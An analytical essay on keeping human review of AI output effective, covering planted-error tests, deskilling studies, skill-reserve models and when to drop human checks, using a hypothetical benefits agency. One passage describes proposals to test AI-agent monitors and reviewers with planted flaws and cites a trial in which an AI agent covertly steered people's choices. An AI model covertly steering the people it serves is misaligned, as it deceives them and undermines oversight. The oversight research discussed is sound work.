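### Where planted errors go wrong

A planted error that looks artificial is too easy to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that 34 percent of the projected images they studied looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. Some of the weapons appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or float above a laptop. The figure was 8 percent when the weapon was inside a bag and 65 percent when it lay among loose items in a tray. A planted error in a benefits draft could also look artificial, for example if an officer changes the income figure but leaves the AI's explanation of the original one. The agency can avoid much of this by reusing mistakes that the system made. Its caseworkers correct dozens every week, and each one needs only a new file around it. However, these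 are all errors that somebody caught, so the collection will lean toward the easier ones.

Staff and managers can also learn to beat the test. US airports have long run covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items past screeners, and local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) organized many of them. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. Three years later GAO found that TSA still could not ensure the quality of the tests its airport staff ran. This could happen without cheating, because a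 local manager who runs the test, knows the staff and looks better when they pass has little reason to make it harder. Someone outside the reviewing team should choose the planted errors and keep the list of where they are.

The same audit shows that a testing program can lapse unnoticed. The projection software was incompatible with new X-ray machines at some airports, so TSA switched it off there for an extended period. Older machines could not send their results automatically, and some airports never sent them by hand. In 2013 nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results, and TSA had no process for detecting the missing reports. It fixed the reporting after GAO complained. An office that changes its case-management software could easily lose its planted errors the same way, and its dashboard would then show no misses because reviewers were no longer being tested.

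Employees have reason to dislike being tested in secret. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people who know how they are measured will work to improve their scores. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. The airport figures are a partial argument against this, because each person sees so few planted items that an office that punishes individuals for misses will mostly be punishing bad luck. The agency could tell everyone that it plants errors, publish the result for the whole office, and show each caseworker only their own misses. Staff who expect planted errors may look harder, which would make the measured catch rate too high. That seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving them about the existence of the test.

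Planting errors in live cases can do harm, because a caseworker who misses one approves a wrong decision about a real applicant. Airport screening tests don't carry this risk, since the gun projected onto the screener's image was never in the bag. It is safer to use altered copies of closed cases, with new names and dates, and to have the software stop the resulting decisions from being issued. Each copy takes a caseworker about 45 minutes to review, so 100 take about 75 hours. If the agency does plant errors in live drafts, it needs a block that holds each draft until an officer has restored the correct version, and somebody must check regularly that the block works. The agency should also keep planted errors out of any feedback to the AI's provider, which may otherwise train the next version on approvals of deliberate mistakes.

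The hardest problem with testing reviewers on planted errors is that the test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A tester who planted only false statements would not have discovered this blind spot, and human reviewers may have different ones. Omissions also matter in ordinary work. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a summary made entirely of true statements can reverse the meaning of its source by what it leaves out.

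An AI that directs reviewers' attention can make them miss errors elsewhere. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave professional airport screeners a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas. When it framed something harmless while a knife or gun lay elsewhere in the bag, screeners missed more knives. The experiment was randomized and used realistic images. It suggests that an office whose AI highlights doubtful passages could test its reviewers by planting errors in the passages the AI doesn't highlight.

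The best reason to keep reworking a random sample of live cases from scratch is that no list of planted errors will ever be complete. Reworking cases lets an organization discover errors it had not imagined and add each new kind to the list. The benefits agency would have found the seasonal-income error this way long before month sixteen.

### Bringing the method to AI output

Few organizations have tried planting errors in AI output to test the people who check it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experimental research on such checking uses artificial tasks and indirect measures of performance. For now, the case for planting errors rests on the airport evidence and several recent proposals.

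Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors "canaries" and want deployers to put them in the output of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also propose testing the agent itself, for instance by asking it to summarize a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. The ICO's *Human review* guidance for organizations that use AI lists "mystery shopping" as one option, which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their involvement is meaningful.

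The AI safety organization Apollo Research has made the most detailed proposal, though it is meant for companies that build advanced AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that these companies plant flaws throughout their AI agents' work and report the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo has already tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They cite two precedents: the fake weapon images that the TSA inserts into baggage X-rays, and the rule that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory. They would also test senior decision-makers by submitting flawed proposals and counting how many are overruled. In one trial they cite, people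 chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting, and did so 86 percent of the time.

The requirement to plant flaws throughout the work, and not just in the part that people review, matters for ordinary deployers. At the AI companies, people review less than 0.01 percent of what the agents do, so even perfect reviewers would catch almost nothing by themselves. The benefits agency has a milder version of this problem once it lets caseworkers approve routine renewals in batches. If half of all drafts go through in batches that nobody reads, and caseworkers catch 80 percent of the errors in the other half, a test confined to the files they open would show a catch rate of 80 percent, while the agency's true rate would be 40 percent. The agency therefore has to plant flaws in the AI's drafts before the software decides which ones a person will read.

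## Do exercises without the AI keep people able to do the work?

If tests show that the benefits agency's caseworkers are missing more errors, an obvious remedy is to have them decide some cases without the AI. The agency originally planned one day of this every quarter, but managers cancelled it. Such planned periods, called manual-operation exercises, make sense if people lose skill when a machine does the work and if occasional unaided work prevents the loss. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of conflicting evidence about whether people lose skill, but hardly any about whether the exercises prevent it.

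### Two studies of colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centers installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

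The centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies unaided. Few offices would schedule that much practice. If the doctors did lose skill, regular unaided work failed to prevent it, which suggests that an AI-free day once a quarter may not be enough either.

But a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the AI, and much else changed at these centers. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted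 that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they inspect the bowel wall.

Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, though it couldn't account for unrecorded differences. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they started using it. Lost skill could explain that, but so could rushed examinations or a group of patients with fewer adenomas. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

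A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

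| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, and the less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

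This is also a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, so a loss smaller than the Polish one could have gone unnoticed.

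Pedersen and colleagues think both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may wear off after people stop. That would only partly reassure an office that uses AI every day, because its staff would be at their weakest at the start of an outage. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, whom the AI did not help, paid little attention to it and so did not get worse without it.

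Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, though again learning over that time could have masked a decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effect is, and this still seems true for colonoscopy.

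### People who learn the job with AI

New staff may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors already had, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and the evidence on this includes randomized trials. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 software developers (a figure from Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*) learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, reports that those with the assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code is wrong, and a reviewer of AI output has to work out something similar.

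The trial measured what people learned in one session, so it applies more to the benefits agency's new recruits than to caseworkers with ten years' experience. Other trials suggest that how people use the AI matters a lot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly gave some of 354 people an AI assistant for fraction problems, then took it away. People who had used it did worse on the remaining problems and gave up more readily. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had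 it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that forecasts based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. A recruit's excellent decisions with the AI may therefore be a poor guide to how the office would cope without it.

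The case closest to an ordinary office involves accounting software without AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a case study of one group, but the accountants had used the system for far longer than any of the trials lasted, which matters because offices should worry about skills being lost slowly over years.

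### What pilots forget

Airlines have long worried that automation weakens pilots' skills. Gan and Gan, whose test for reviewers appeared in the previous section, also collect the evidence on pilots. In a simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the weakened skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. These skills are much closer to a caseworker's job than hand-flying is.

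Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) were less sure that pilots keep their manual flying skills. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study is observational, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as which aircraft they fly. Still, it is the best evidence in this section that practice maintains a skill.

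In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. Three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually and had no process to ensure that they stayed proficient. So nobody could tell whether the advice had worked. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it told caseworkers to work without the AI "where possible" and never counted the cases they handled that way.

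The FAA's one firm rule about recent practice requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. These are easy to count, but they don't show whether the pilot could diagnose a failure during the hours in between, when the automation does most of the flying.

### The reactor operators' practice floor

American nuclear power plants go further and require a minimum amount of recent work. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to the controls. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

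This design is more likely to last through a busy quarter than the agency's AI-free day was. Nothing happened when managers cancelled that day, so it was easy to cancel again. If an operator misses too many shifts, the plant loses a qualified operator until that person has worked 40 hours under supervision, and the people who draw up the schedule soon have to deal with the gap. This argument rests only on the rule's design, since Gan and Gan cite no study that compares plants with and without the rule.

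A deployer would also have to change what counts as practice. Reactor operators qualify by doing their normal job with whatever automation the plant has. A caseworker who spends 60 hours approving AI drafts has also done the normal job, but hasn't practiced deciding cases without the AI, which the agency would need in an outage. The agency should count only cases that the caseworker decided before seeing a draft.

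Copying the amount as well would be demanding, because 60 hours at 45 minutes a case comes to 80 cases a quarter, about one in eight of those a caseworker handles. The agency's single day every quarter would have covered about ten. Once the agency had cut reviews to 34 minutes, a day without the AI meant finishing roughly ten cases instead of thirteen. Across 30 caseworkers, each such day adds about 100 cases to the backlog, so managers will always have a reason to postpone.

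Caseworkers can meet a minimum quota of unaided cases without keeping the skills it is meant to protect. Under pressure, they will tend to choose simple files, and a manager with a backlog may be glad to let them. Assigning the files at random would prevent that. Caseworkers also need to find out whether their unaided decisions were right. The agency could arrange this with little effort by showing them the AI's draft afterwards and sending any disagreement to a second officer.

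### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how much unaided skill an organization would choose to keep if its managers understood the risk and weighed the costs sensibly. In the model, an automated checker helps people find errors but sometimes breaks down. Practice and training maintain people's own skill but cost money.

The model uses d′, the sensitivity index from the previous section, which measures how well reviewers tell flawed work from sound work. It squares the index because independent sources of evidence then simply add up:

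d′² = 0.25 + K + C

Here 0.25 is what people can manage without special training, K is the skill they gain from practice and training, and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If reviewers wrongly challenge 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentage.

Suppose people have a skill of 0.48 and a weak checker contributes 2.25. They catch about 53 percent of errors, and one more unit of skill would raise that to 64 percent. With an excellent checker contributing 16, the same people catch 99.3 percent, and the extra unit of skill would add only 0.2 percentage points. Training that improves results so little is hard to justify, so the organization with the better checker spends less on it.

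The loss becomes apparent when the checker fails. The table gives Gan and Gan's results for three otherwise identical organizations after a long period without a breakdown.

| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
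| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker does no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, its people catch 21.5 percent of errors, not far above the 12.6 percent that untrained people would catch. They then retrain, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

These are simulation results, and nobody has observed them in a real organization. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, including a checker that is unavailable 20 percent of the time and a skill that fades by 15 percent each period. The result also depends on skill being worth less when the checker is good, so it may not hold if experts get more out of a good checker than novices do. Users of the better checker still miss fewer errors overall in the simulation, at 8.8 percent in the long run compared with 15.0 percent for users of the weakest.

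The model is worth taking seriously because its managers foresee the loss of skill and count the full harm of every error, yet still let the reserve of skill run down, since breakdowns are uncommon and practice is expensive. Real managers often have weaker incentives to maintain skill. When an organization with the middle checker bears only 30 percent of the harm its errors cause, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and catches 23 percent of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 50 percent. The benefits agency is surely nearer to that case, since the people it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm.

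An outside requirement could change the choice. In the simulation, requiring that people be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker adds no cost for organizations with either of the two weaker checkers, because they already meet the requirement. It adds about 15 percent to the costs of an organization with the best checker. Whether a particular skill is worth that cost is part of deciding whether to remove a human check, which the next section covers.

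### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organization might plan to save the money and retrain people if the AI ever fails. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why that leaves a gap, since skill goes on fading until the new training takes effect. The reserve an organization needs at the start of a breakdown is

K × q^-(L-1)

where K is now the skill the job requires, q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help.

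Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10 percent of their skill each month, and new training first helps four months after the breakdown begins. An organization that starts at 1 falls to 0.90 after one month, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it is below the required level almost immediately. It needs to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000, just as the new training arrives.

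At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the same rule means that if the agency wants caseworkers to catch 80 percent of errors in the fourth month, they must be catching about 89 percent when the AI fails. A team that starts the outage at 80 percent will soon fall below the standard.

The loss rate and the delay in this example are invented, so an office would have to measure its own. The delay is fairly easy to measure, because most offices know how long a new recruit takes to become competent. The loss rate is much harder. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect one period's loss in their simulation, so an organization would need to pool results from many people or wait longer between tests.

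The rule probably also overstates the reserve needed by an office where people do the work by hand during the outage, since doing so is practice. An office also needs less reserve if help is already on the way, such as a class of trainees due to finish next month. The agency can also be more cautious while the AI is down. In the simulation, letting reviewers wrongly challenge 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors caught by the weakest team from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no extra skill. For the agency, that would mean sending more cases to a senior officer and making some applicants wait. It could sustain this for a week but not for four months.

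### Outage drills find different problems

Practice keeps individuals able to decide cases, while an outage drill tests whether the whole service can keep running. An organization can succeed at one and fail at the other. The reactor rules provide for both, with regular shifts to keep operators in practice and rehearsals to prepare them for emergencies.

Hospitals need drills because a cyber-attack can cut off their computer systems. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its systems, and hospital staff went back to pen and paper. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, named cyber-attacks as one way doctors who have grown used to AI could suddenly lose it. In a typical downtime drill, a ward works from paper forms without its electronic records. The drill tests whether the forms are where they should be and whether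 staff can still order a blood test, but not whether a doctor who has used AI for five years can still spot what the AI used to point out.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. But a bank can do much of this testing by switching to a backup data center, without anyone doing the software's work by hand. If the backup runs the same AI model, any fault in the model will be there too.

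The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. It had dropped the lessons years earlier, so it had to rebuild the skill.

A drill at the benefits agency would have shown that it had too few caseworkers to work without the AI, which no test of skill could show. With 40 caseworkers, the agency could decide all 2,000 applications a week by hand at 45 minutes each. After ten caseworkers left, the remaining 30 could decide only 1,500. Every week without the AI would have added 500 applications to the backlog, even if the caseworkers' judgment had not declined. A one-day drill might not reveal the shortage, because staff can work late for a day. The agency should compare how many applications it finished during the drill with how many arrived, and decide in advance whose applications would wait.

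### The experiment nobody has run

Doctors have proposed scheduled work without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also proposes regular cases without AI, mainly to measure what clinicians can do alone. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to the letters, described their Polish study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

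No study has yet tested whether scheduled work without AI preserves the skill of checking AI output, which most offices need every day. Deciding a case alone is a different task from finding the error in a finished draft. A caseworker who can calculate a seasonal worker's income correctly may still accept a wrong figure if the draft includes a fluent explanation for it. Experts are also prone to automation bias, so exercises that maintain expertise may not be enough to keep people reading AI drafts critically.

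Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a randomized trial that would come close to testing this. Three groups would check factual claims, one with an AI that gives its verdict immediately, one with an AI that shows the evidence and asks for their judgment before giving its own, and one without AI. A fourth group would do an unrelated task. Later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Trattner reviewed studies of AI and learning in several fields and found that none could substitute for such a trial.

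The version in which people judge the evidence before seeing the verdict could build practice into ordinary work. The benefits agency did something similar at the start, when caseworkers read the file before they opened the draft. If this preserves skill as well as an AI-free day does, it would have the advantage of being harder to cancel in a busy week, though the agency's caseworkers dropped it within three months. Trattner's final test measures unaided judgment, so it would not show whether people had become better at catching a working AI's mistakes.

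Gan and Gan suggest giving a checking tool to different teams in a random order, testing each team repeatedly without it, and randomly assigning some teams extra training to see whether that prevents a decline. An agency could run its own smaller trial by picking 20 of its 40 caseworkers at random to work without the AI for one day every two weeks, while the others worked as usual. After six months, it would test both groups on unaided files and on AI drafts with planted errors. If 2 percent of the drafts contained a planted error, each group would see 100 of them in five weeks. That is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from 60 percent, but not from 75 percent. If the practice group did better on the unaided files but no better on the drafts, the agency would know that the AI-free days were preparing caseworkers for an outage but not improving their daily review.

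## When is it right to remove a human check?

Planted errors and AI-free days are worth the expense only if the human check is worth keeping, and sometimes it isn't. As AI systems improve, an organization may be adapting sensibly when it cuts back human review, since keeping every reviewer can cost money and make decisions worse.

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers catch 80 percent of wrong drafts and challenge 5 percent of correct ones, and that one in four of those mistaken challenges ends in a wrong decision. While the system is wrong in 4 percent of cases, review halves the number of wrong decisions, from 80 a week to 40. Caseworkers miss 16 errors and create 24. Now suppose the provider cuts the error rate to 1 percent and caseworkers carry on as before. Without review the agency would issue 20 wrong decisions a week, and with review it issues about 29. Review improves accuracy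 only if

e × H > (1 − e) × F × s

where e is the system's error rate, H the share of errors that reviewers catch, F the share of correct drafts they challenge, and s the share of those challenges that end badly. With these figures, review stops helping once the error rate drops below about 1.5 percent. Real caseworkers would probably challenge fewer drafts as errors became rarer, which would lower both H and F, so the agency would have to measure both again.

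### When people add to an AI's accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The combination did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, which is what most reviewers do. The experiments predate current systems, but that probably strengthens the objection to human checks, since AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

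Breast screening offers evidence from real work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 9 percent more). The AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists (7 percent fewer to 4 percent more), so the remaining radiologist seems to have added a little. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing how many were called back. How much a person adds may depend on the task. Sánchez notes that the strongest evidence for AI support in medicine comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI points to something in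 an image.

Review also takes time away from other cases. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office as a queue for human attention. In the model, AI relieves an overloaded office only if reviewing its work and repairing the errors that reviewers miss is expected to take less time than doing the work by hand. When the queue is long, reviewers who want to minimize total delay should check fewer drafts and spend less time even on the ones that look risky. By that standard, the agency's lighter checking during its backlog may have been efficient.

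But the model counts only errors that create more work for the office. If the agency dropped review and every wrong decision led to a five-hour appeal, appeals would take an average of 12 minutes per case, well below the 34 minutes that review takes. If only one wronged applicant in five appealed, the average would be 2.4 minutes. Removing the check would look better if fewer people appealed, even though the same number had lost their benefits.

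### A removal done by experiment

Swedish researchers deliberately removed a human check and measured the effect. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

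Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of about 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3 percent.

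The benefits agency also cut back a second check in month six, when managers told the second officer to recheck one decision in thirty instead of one in ten. The agency made this cut differently from the first.

| | Swedish trial | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Interval cancers will rise by no more than 20 percent | None in writing; managers assume the system has improved |
| Control group | About 53,000 women with two radiologists and no AI | None; the cut applies to every case |
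| Outcome | Interval cancers, chosen before the trial began | Corrections, which managers interpret after seeing them fall |
| Who answers for it | A named investigator and the regional health authority | Nobody in particular |

Lång's registration of the trial, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), went online three days before the first woman joined. It contains the 20 percent limit, which reflects the researchers' value judgment that up to a fifth more interval cancers would be acceptable in return for less work. Some patients might think that too generous, and the result met the limit only narrowly, since the data are compatible with an 18 percent rise. But anyone could read the limit before the results came in, so the researchers couldn't change it afterwards without being caught.

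They also planned for things going wrong. They scheduled a safety analysis partway through, which required more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The group had 6.1. Mammograms that the AI failed to process went through the ordinary reading procedure.

The trial doesn't show that AI can replace the reviewer, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, so the trial doesn't show whether dropping the second reader would have been safe without that help.

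Before each session in the trial, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so they worked without AI in roughly half their sessions. Radiologists at a hospital that adopts the new procedure for everyone will lose that practice reading without AI, so the trial can't show how well they will read after five years.

The AI will change too. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography AI. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which patients get a second reader. This update looks like an improvement, but a hospital would have to check that for itself.

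Such trials will also be harder for offices because their mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A missed cancer is usually discovered later, and Sweden has a registry that records it, but a wrongly refused applicant may give up. The agency would have to plant errors to measure the effect of removing the check. To show with reasonable confidence that the removal lowers a 90 percent catch rate by no more than 5 points, it would need about 565 planted errors with the check and 565 without. At 40 a week in total, the trial would be slow but feasible, taking about 28 weeks.

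### Letting a second AI do the checking

A second AI could replace the human check at much lower cost if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. In the experiment with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, Litvak found that pooling the results of different systems helped a lot, while running the same model three times found nothing extra. But the different systems also missed some of the same errors. The best OpenAI model caught 71 errors, the best Anthropic model 60 and the best Google model 42, while two commercial review tools caught 57 and 30. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about two of the 100 errors, but they all missed at least seven.

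An AI may be worse at checking another AI's draft than at finding those errors in papers by people, because both AIs may have learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So a deployer should choose a checker from another provider, but should still test the pair on planted errors.

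False alarms need testing as well. Litvak didn't measure them, and somebody has to read the 512 comments that the best system made on ten papers.

For some errors, ordinary software is a better checker than a person or an AI. If the rules specify which months count toward a seasonal worker's income, a short program can apply them consistently to all 2,000 files a week, but it will catch only the errors that somebody thought to write a rule for.

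### Amazon's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, argued against human approval of AI agents' actions in a 2026 interview with the technology site The Register. He said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* adds that Brandwine has been speaking about normalization of deviance since at least 2017.

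Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had already published a fuller version of the argument in April. According to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, asking people to approve too many actions makes approval "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shifts liability to people who were bound to fail. AWS would have people decide on high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions, and use software outside the agent to limit what the agent can do. Each type of operation could move from prior approval to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy, if the record supported it, and AWS would bring people back if the evidence worsened. AWS is more cautious in its technical guidance, which still requires one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes.

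*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS launched a product at its December 2026 conference that checks agents against fixed rules. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, pointed out that an agent with a 0.1 percent error rate will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about a third of the time. That is a good argument for checking agents, and for not relying on a tired person to do it, though Amazon has an interest in this conclusion because it sells both AI agents and the tools for controlling them.

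Amazon's experience partly supports both sides. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on the company's retail website in one week in March. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated wiki. So a person had a chance to catch the AI's mistake before it affected the website, and didn't. But according to internal documents, a senior executive responded by promising "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements.

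AWS wants organizations to log what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what actually happened, then expand the agent's autonomy when these agree. But a reviewer who approves everything unread will always agree with the agent, and that agreement will count as evidence for removing the review. Only the record of what happened can reveal this, and at the benefits agency most errors would never be recorded. Amazon's principle that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for its actions has a similar weakness, because it works well for outages, which everybody notices, but not for errors that nobody notices.

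### Average loss or a guaranteed minimum

Even with good evidence about ordinary weeks, an agency still has to decide what to do when the AI fails. Suppose a faulty update makes the agency's system produce 500 wrong drafts in a week. If the agency had removed its human check, staff would be out of practice and catch 20 percent of them, so 400 wrong decisions would go out. If it had kept the check, staff would catch 80 percent and 100 would go out. In a normal week, the agency issues 10 wrong decisions without the check and 15 with it, because reviewers introduce errors into some correct drafts.

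If the system fails one week in 100, removing the check gives the lower average, 13.9 wrong decisions a week against 15.9. If it fails one week in 50, keeping the check gives the lower average, 16.7 against 17.8. To choose by the average, the agency would have to know how often the system fails, and it probably hasn't had the system long enough to find out. A guaranteed minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors even in a bad week, requires the check in both cases. Gan and Gan count it as an advantage of a minimum that nobody has to estimate the probability of a rare failure.

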